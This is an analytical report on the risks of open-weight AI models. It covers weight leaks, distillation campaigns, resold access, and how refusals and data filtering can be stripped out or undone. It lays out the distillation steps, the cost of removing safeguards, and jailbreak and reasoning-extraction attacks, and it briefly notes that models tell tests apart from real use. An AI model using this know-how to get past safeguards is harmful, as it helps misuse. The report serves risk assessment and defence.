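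One members-only archive tries to keep open models from disappearing by rewarding users who share them, with four times the usual credit for a model that has only one remaining copy. At the end of November 2026 it listed 33 items, 23 of them altered to stop the model refusing requests, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum. All the originals were still available on Hugging Face, so the archive was mostly a backup in case they were removed later. With such an archive, even an unpopular model may survive after its host takes it down.

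Takedowns still have some use. Besides hindering casual misuse, they discourage businesses from offering the model.

### The unsettled question of copyright

When Meta had the GitHub projects removed, it claimed to be "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA. The removal did not settle whether this was true. US law protects a website from liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a valid notice, so a site has good reason to comply without judging the claim. The uploader can object, and the site may then restore the material unless the claimant goes to court.

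Copyright in the United States protects expression by human authors. A model's weights may not qualify, because an algorithm calculates them and no engineer chooses their individual values. A developer can respond that people chose the training data, the design and the settings, and that weights resemble the compiled form of a computer program, which copyright protects. But a developer's choices determine the weights much less directly than the code a programmer writes determines the compiled program.

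Without copyright, developers would have to rely on other rights. A licence is a contract, but it may not bind someone who downloaded the file from a torrent and never accepted the terms. Trade secret law can apply to a thief or to an employee who breaks a promise of confidentiality, but it offers less help once a leak has made the secret widely known. European law also protects some databases, though it is unclear whether weights would count as one.

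Legal uncertainty about who owns leaked weights affects companies more than criminals. A company that builds on them risks a lawsuit however the courts decide. Someone who uses them anonymously for fraud is already breaking the law and has little reason to care about ownership.

### The danger to people who download the files

Unofficial model files can also harm the people who download them. In May 2026 criminals posted a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information. The fake came with software that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. The criminals had probably inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy, so it isn't a reliable count of victims. Hugging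 Face disabled the page, and researchers found six more with similar software, including one named after DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In November, a larger search of all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Their uploaders had advertised them as "uncensored", meaning without the usual refusals. Opening the files did no harm unless the victim also ran a command the model generated or let an AI agent run commands by itself. Five is a tiny share, but the search covered only one kind of trick, and antivirus programs had missed these files.

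One of the two accounts involved had also created 12 empty pages named after models people expected soon. A rumoured leak would give criminals the same opportunity, because many people would hurry to download a file they couldn't compare with an official version. The alleged Anthropic model came with custom code for downloaders to run on their own machines, which would be risky whether or not the weights are real.

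Official pages are safer, but their safety depends on the host's security. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. Users can check an unofficial copy of a published model by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, with that of the original. All 33 items in the members-only archive passed this check. A match proves that the copy is exact, so the copy is only as trustworthy as the original. Leaked models usually have no official fingerprint to compare against.

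## Accounting for distillation and resold access

A developer can keep its weights secure and still lose some of the advantage they provide, because distillation (training one model on another's outputs) requires only ordinary access to the model being copied.

### How distillation works

The process has four steps.

1. Write a large number of prompts that call for the skills in question.
2. Collect the answers of the stronger model (the teacher), with its working where possible.
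3. Train another model (the student) to give similar answers.
4. Train the student further by trial and error, rewarding it when it solves a problem. This is reinforcement learning.

Developers can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to use, as the US think tank CNAS (2026) points out. Most distillation is legitimate. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and some sell it as a service. Distillation originally meant training the student model on the probability the teacher model gives to every possible next word. A rival who uses a hosted model usually gets only the finished text, which contains less information.

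### What the student learns

The best example of distillation in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is from early 2025, when DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table shows R1 and three of these smaller models. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA covers PhD-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
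|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. Methods for solving familiar kinds of problem carry over better than broad knowledge does, even to small models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to recall facts less well. Distillation alone is probably not enough for reasoning across many kinds of task either, so the student's developer still has to build practice tasks and pay for reinforcement learning.

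A student model may not inherit its teacher's safeguards. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, warns that a rival can copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures. Distillation doesn't copy filters that run on the teacher's server, and a student trained only on helpful answers sees no examples of refusal. Blocking harmful requests to the teacher doesn't fully solve this, because a student trained on harmless programming and security work may learn skills that also apply to attacks, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

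### How much distillation and staff movement explain

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet open models have stayed within months of closed ones. Epoch AI considers how companies with so much less computing might keep up.

Staff who change jobs take ideas with them, and knowing that something works encourages others to try it. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But researchers and ideas move in both directions, and the richer companies pay better. Even a company that learned a rival's methods on launch day would need perhaps three months to train its own model. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power.

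It considers distillation a better explanation. Its weak guess is that distillation cuts the computing needed for broadly similar ability by a factor of several, but less than ten, and by a larger factor for a narrow skill. The evidence is patchy. For example, the research model Olmo 3 beat similar open models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training.

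A rough formula turns such a saving into time. If distillation cuts the cost of training by a factor s, and that cost falls by a factor r each year anyway, then:

months saved = 12 × ln(s) / ln(r)

At the 3.6-fold yearly fall estimated earlier from image recognition, a threefold saving from distillation would shorten the lag by about ten months, and a twofold saving by about six and a half. The true effect is probably smaller, because a company that couldn't distil would spend more or find other methods. Still, distillation could plausibly explain much of why the lag is so short.

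Forecasters should not subtract these months from the published lag, because the open models used to estimate it already had whatever help distillation gave them. An adjustment makes sense only if distillation becomes easier or harder, or if someone is copying a particular dangerous skill.

### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and other request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic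 to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic published a second set of counts in September, and they were much higher. The figures below come from the February statement and two summaries of the September report, The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
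|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, July |
| Z.ai | None reported | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000, March and April |

Exchanges vary widely in length, so these counts are only a loose guide to how much a student model could learn. Epoch AI considers 10,000 tokens per exchange a plausible average. On that assumption, MiniMax had collected at least 100 billion tokens by February, far more than the roughly 4 billion DeepSeek used to train the student models it distilled from R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 1.5 billion tokens, too few to explain much of its progress. Part of the later increase may reflect better detection.

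Anthropic describes its evidence but has not published the underlying records. It has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. But other companies have reported similar activity. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress.

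The clearest legal complaint about this is breach of contract, and calling it theft goes further. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described it as a breach of the companies' terms of service. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation through closed services a long-standing grey area. In it, Nathan Lambert says that his institute's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models and that Elon Musk's xAI distilled from OpenAI.

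### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on July 16, 2026. Users soon shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then found that K3 did this in a notable share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model produced the text or whether Moonshot collected it on purpose.

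On July 21, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, answered that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's design and that K3 was not a copy of an existing model. He said a new training method made 20 trillion tokens as useful as 40 trillion would normally be, as 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* reports. His answer leaves open whether Moonshot also used some of Claude's outputs.

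The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist. The Chinese embassy called the claim "entirely unfounded", according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training. If so, the extra computing power would explain part of K3's ability without distillation.

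Researchers objected that there was no public evidence for the distillation claim, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a rival company, attacked K3's open release but accepted that distillation alone could not have produced its performance, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*.

Another objection is that Moonshot had too little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and K3 opened to customers 37 days later. The US order kept Fable offline from the evening of June 12 until July 1, so Moonshot could have used it for only about 18 of those days. Training a model of K3's size from scratch takes months, so Fable can't be the source of most of K3's ability.

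Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training. Its 23 million exchanges between May and July average about 250,000 a day. At that pace, it could have collected 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used for R1's students, in a little over three days. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows how quickly such a campaign can change targets. But 800,000 examples might do less for a model as large and capable as K3 than they did for the Qwen students.

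Anthropic's later account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives the claim little support. It mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and unwire.hk's summary links the targeting of Fable to Z.ai. The requests that Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus models. But Anthropic included only selected cases, and Moonshot may have reached Fable through accounts that Anthropic never traced.

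In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the White House's claim. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but gives no amount. It also mistakenly lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although all three came out after that period. This error is a reason not to treat the advisory's lists of models as precise. Moonshot probably trained on Claude's outputs, but the specific claim about Fable remains unproven.

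It is unclear whether Bessent carried out his threat against Moonshot. On October 19 the United States did sanction five Chinese entities, but over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). A week later China proposed rules that would let it punish foreign organisations for taking Chinese trade secrets.

Moonshot had promised to release K3's full weights by July 27, five days after Bessent made his threat. Sanctions could make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips or sell its services, and could discourage US companies from hosting its models, but they couldn't undo a release.

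### Getting round the provider's rules

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so distillers and ordinary users there go through resellers. The US agencies call these services "transfer stations". A reseller opens many accounts and passes its customers' requests through them. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

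Resold access still runs on the provider's servers, so the model's refusals and the classifiers that check each exchange keep working. Safeguards that depend on knowing the user are less effective, because the provider sees the reseller's account, which may combine hundreds of people's requests or contain only a fraction of one person's. If the provider bans that account, the customer can continue through another one.

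A stolen account key works until someone notices the theft and cancels it. Whoever uses it looks to the provider like an established customer. That customer's good record may delay suspicion, and the first warning may be an unexpected bill. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking hacker who used stolen keys to attack several victims.

Some services sell one model under another's name. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi customers to Claude in ten days, and presented the answers as Kimi's own. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that the forwarded text included working login details for a Russian government database. The users did not know that their data was reaching an American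 company.

Such traffic is difficult for Anthropic to interpret because it consists of real people's questions and lacks the repetition that usually reveals a distillation campaign. It also makes hosted services less reliable for measuring the lag, because a test on a service that secretly uses Claude would partly measure Claude. Evaluators should therefore run the downloaded weights themselves when they can.

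Resold access can give someone planning misuse the newest closed model immediately, but the provider can still block their requests and learn from them. A downloadable model takes longer to become available, and nobody monitors its use.

### What the countermeasures achieve

Closing accounts has not stopped distillation. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, and the activity increased over the summer. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Bans raise the cost of a distillation campaign, but nobody has published an estimate of the increase. Developers also share signs of these campaigns with one another, which helps when a distiller spreads its requests over several companies.

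As a more targeted defence, providers often show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer. Distillers try to recover the full reasoning. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described one such attempt, which had begun in early July. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

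On November 20, OpenAI published the clearest measurements so far. It used automated attackers that adapted their methods as they tried to extract reasoning from its models. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

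Collecting 800,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 1.5 million attempts at the old rate for earlier requests and 400 million at the new rate, which is well over twice the total that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. But these rates are averages from OpenAI's own tests, and a determined attacker would keep using whichever method worked best.

The defence also leaves the visible answers exposed. To test how much this matters, OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a normal user sees. After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only at the highest amount of computing tested,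 and the other student did better when both had less. Hiding the reasoning may therefore protect the strongest hacking performance, but a student can still learn a lot from visible answers.

Researchers have also tried to make the answers themselves less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) presents a way to choose a model's words so that its reasoning still leads to good answers but is less useful for training a student model. In one test described in a talk on the paper, the teacher model stayed at 80% accuracy while the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. The speaker expected distillers could find a way round the method. The US agencies recommend a related approach, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but a provider that suspects the wrong customer would be selling worse answers to an innocent one.

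Keeping a model from the public is a stronger defence, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. A few intruders, like those who gained access to Mythos Preview in April, would find it hard to send millions of requests unnoticed. For a withheld model, a forecaster should therefore count the time to large-scale distillation from general release. Other developers can still reach the same ability through their own research, and the time for that should be counted from an earlier date.

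## Checking which safeguards survive once weights are public

A closed model's refusals and filters still apply to customers who use it through a reseller. Once people have a copy of the weights, the only protections left are those built into the weights, which they can modify.

### Which safeguards need a provider

A provider is whoever runs the servers, which can be a closed model's developer or a company that hosts an open-weight model.

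| Safeguard | On a provider's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work | Work until someone removes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work | Work only if the holder installs them |
| Monitoring for misuse | Works | Stops |
| Account bans | Work | Stop |
| Withdrawal or repair | Works for every user | Works only for future downloads |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Works | Works until further training restores the knowledge |

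Refusal training is stored in the weights, so a copy keeps it, but anyone who has the weights can remove it. Many people can instead download a version that someone else has altered. In October 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions with refusals removed, according to CBS News. One model can have many such listings, so this is not a count of how many different models people have altered.

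Filters are programs separate from the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the French company Mistral recently released Shieldstral, a filter that screens text and images against written rules. Shieldstral helps a responsible company that hosts an open model, but a person planning misuse has no reason to install it.

Monitoring and bans work only if the provider sees the requests. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

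Hosted models can be jailbroken too. The safety organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, xAI and Google can fix these for all their users.

### How GLM-5.2's refusals compared with those of US models

CAISI tested what GLM-5.2 could do and what it would refuse to do. For the ability tests, CAISI switched off the US models' filters to measure those models' full abilities. The first two rows of the table cover hacking, and the third covers science.

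| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for flaws in Chrome | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

For the refusal tests, CAISI switched the US models' filters back on and ran GLM-5.2 without filters on its own servers. This compares what the public gets in each case, but it can't separate the effect of the developers' refusal training from the effect of the filters.

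GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It still did so when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made the answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved writing working exploits and stated no malicious purpose. Its refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on how a request is worded, and an attacker can leave out the purpose.

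In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the US models, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct. It also didn't test dangerous biological skills directly. GLM-5.2's science score suggests it has plenty of general scientific knowledge, but that is weak evidence of how much it could help someone make a weapon.

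In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The newer Kimi K3 also helped with exploits and simulated attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

CAISI didn't test any model with its trained refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Anthropic ran that test on GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had delayed publishing. As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but it refused only 6% of them after Anthropic removed its trained refusals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but OpenAI got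 a similar result with its own model. A good refusal score for an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person could do with it.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained private versions of it to be as harmful as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the adversary they had in mind as someone who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

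The team first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version for biology, with web access, and another for hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

The modification mattered in one biology test, which required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would not have revealed this knowledge.

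OpenAI then compared the modified versions with o3, its leading closed model at the time, which it had rated below "High" risk. In biology, High risk means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two performed about equally on average. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach High risk in either field.

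Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to assess marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. After the extra training, gpt-oss was generally the best, and on SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public.

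The extra training made little difference in hacking. The modified model still performed worse than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and trouble with tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

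OpenAI was judging its own product, and its conclusion applies only to that model. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 have since become much better at long attacks. The method remains more useful than the result because any developer can repeat it on a new model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Refusals stop a model from using knowledge it still has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing documents on dangerous subjects from the training data. In the clearest test of this, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with such documents and some without.

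The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second AI model in the final stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

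The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biological text. Earlier safeguards, added after a model's main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps (updates of the weights) of further training. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Training them on ordinary text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguard the team used for comparison.

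The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes text on the forbidden subject, helped. But no combination of safeguards held up when someone both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. Even so, a model may help someone use a technical document they don't understand.

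Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what earlier safeguards withstood, but running them costs little. O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks in about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 8.5 chip-hours per attack. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) round this up to 10 chip-hours and assume a price of $5 each, for a total of $50. They conclude that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

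Getting the data may be the larger obstacle. The biological text came from a research collection that, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to build. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble something similar. For some specialised models, though, the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. This reduced the models' performance on viral proteins, but further training on the missing data restored it and cost only $47 to $79 for the largest model.

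That model had 3 billion parameters, and restoring the knowledge took three to six times as much computing as it did for a model with 650 million. The cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown how far the trend continues. Even a thousandfold increase would bring the cost to about $80,000, far below the budget OpenAI assumed.

Safeguards built with newer methods may take more training to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on filtered data while actively suppressing medical knowledge. Restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training as it did with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack, the computing would still cost only about $1,000.

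Filtering out only some of the relevant training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking skill is probably hard to filter out, because much of it comes from ordinary programming.

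### What a check before release should measure

A developer about to publish a model's weights should test the version that a determined person could make from them. That means removing the refusals, training the model for the harm in question and giving it the tools, documents and repeated attempts that an adversary would have. If the developer filtered the training data, it should also measure how much further training is needed to restore the missing knowledge and what the data for that training would cost.

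The comparison with other open models needs the same care:

added capability = modified new model − best existing open model, modified with equal effort

OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, so its comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. If similar training had raised DeepSeek R1's score by four points, most or all of gpt-oss's lead on SecureBio's tests would have disappeared. That error makes a release look riskier than it is. Testing the new model with its refusals in place makes a release look safer than it is, which is more dangerous because nobody can reverse the release.

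Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues note that better data, better tools or more training might have produced a stronger model than theirs. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A developer therefore needs a safety margin between the measured result and the level it considers unacceptable, particularly if people will keep improving the model after release.

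### Matching the test to the adversary

A "determined" adversary could be a lone student or a government. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers specify which adversary they mean before testing begins. It describes adversaries by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time.

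Each attribute has four or five levels. For technical skill, people at the lowest level can only write prompts in existing apps. Those at the second can run a model themselves, those at the third can build larger systems around it, and those at the fourth can change its weights. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. The table applies Zhang's levels to the modifications described above.

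| Modification | Likely cost | Lowest skill level needed |
|---|---|---|
| Using a copy from which someone else has removed the refusals | Under $1,000 for light use | Second, or first if someone else hosts it |
| Undoing data filtering in a small model, with data at hand | Under $100 | Fourth |
| The same, but collecting the data first | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars | Fourth, plus expert knowledge of the field |
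| Training like OpenAI's worst-case test | $1 million to $10 million | Fourth |

A refusal that stops people at the first level may not stop those at the second. Data filtering could hold back a small group that can run a model but can't train one, yet fail against a well-funded laboratory. Whether releasing a model is acceptable can therefore depend on the kind of adversary.

What a test should measure also depends on what the attacker already knows, as well as on their money and AI skill. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised microbiologist with access to a university laboratory, several months to spend and less than $1,000. This person already has the knowledge that filtering removes, so the test should measure how much the model helps with planning and solving problems. The other is a group of five criminals with more money and AI skill but little knowledge of their targets.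 For them, the test should measure how much the model speeds up research on a target.

The microbiologist example also shows how easily a profile can go wrong. Zhang describes someone with little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, but assigns the second skill level, which covers people who run their own models. The mismatch matters because whether someone can run their own model determines whether refusals are an obstacle.

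Developers rarely give this much detail. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 companies in April 2026. One described the adversary as a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million for computing. Others mentioned only "terrorists" or "low-skilled" actors, and three described no adversary. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

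### Whether removable safeguards deter casual misuse

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. That is largely true for skilled adversaries, but many people who might misuse a model are not skilled, and some act on impulse. Someone who asks an ordinary app for help with a crime and is refused may not go looking for an altered model.

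CAISI's results give this argument some support. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and copying a public jailbreak usually didn't help. So its refusals obstruct a person who states a harmful purpose and can only type prompts. But CAISI tested the model's answers, not people's behaviour, so its results can't show how many people would give up after a refusal.

Data on past attacks suggests that small obstacles could matter. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. In a US dataset with planning times for 272 cases, about one in five took ten days or less to plan. People with little money and time are less able to retrain a model or build a specialist dataset. But the exceptions can be the worst cases. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in today's money, and the Japanese cult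 Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

Refusals also deter fewer people once altered copies circulate, though this decline is probably slower for the largest models, which are harder to run. Developers still have good reason to include refusals, because they are easy to add and stop some people. But a forecast of serious misuse should assume that a capable adversary will have a version without refusals soon after the weights come out.

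## Sorting harms by how old a model they need

A copy that doesn't refuse harmful requests is only as dangerous as its abilities allow. A model from 2022 is capable enough for some harms, while others may still need one close to the frontier.

### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure the marginal risk of open-weight models against closed models or older technology such as web search. In its simplest form:

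marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

They propose six steps for assessing it, and one of their own examples is sexual images of real people made without consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know or public figures.
2. Describe the risk that already exists. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
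3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across several of them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person. Once someone shares that version, a non-expert will find it much easier to use than Photoshop.
5. Ask how easily the defences could improve. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not generally feasible. Sites can still remove versions made for abuse.
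6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this harm. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. An incomplete analysis may still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show that open weights increase it.

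The choice of baseline matters most when the model is old. Publishing another image model of the 2022 standard has a low marginal risk today, meaning it would add almost no harm, because equivalents are already widely available. The total harm from such models is still large.

The baseline also moves with every release. Suppose ten successive models each add 5% to the harm that existed just before they came out. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the harm by 63%. A developer can detect this buildup by also comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

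Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and covers only harms that someone has already thought of.

### Why age matters more for some harms

A model can cause a fixed-level harm once it reaches a certain level of capability. For example, a fake intimate picture that convinced a woman's colleagues in 2023 would still convince them now, and the better models released since then don't protect her.

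Some harms arise in a contest where attackers and defenders both use AI. Cyberattacks are the main example. Defenders with newer models may find and fix flaws before attackers with older models exploit them.

A threshold harm becomes possible once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and the defence against it is slow or weak. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, a better model might help design a vaccine, but people would still need months to test and manufacture it.

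| Kind of harm | Example | What an old open model can still do | What a forecast needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-level | Abuse images | Everything it could do at release | The date the first open model was good enough |
| Contest | Cyberattack | Less, if defenders use newer models and install the fixes | The lag, and the speed of defenders |
| Threshold | Biological weapons | Little until an open model crosses the threshold | Tests of how close open models are |

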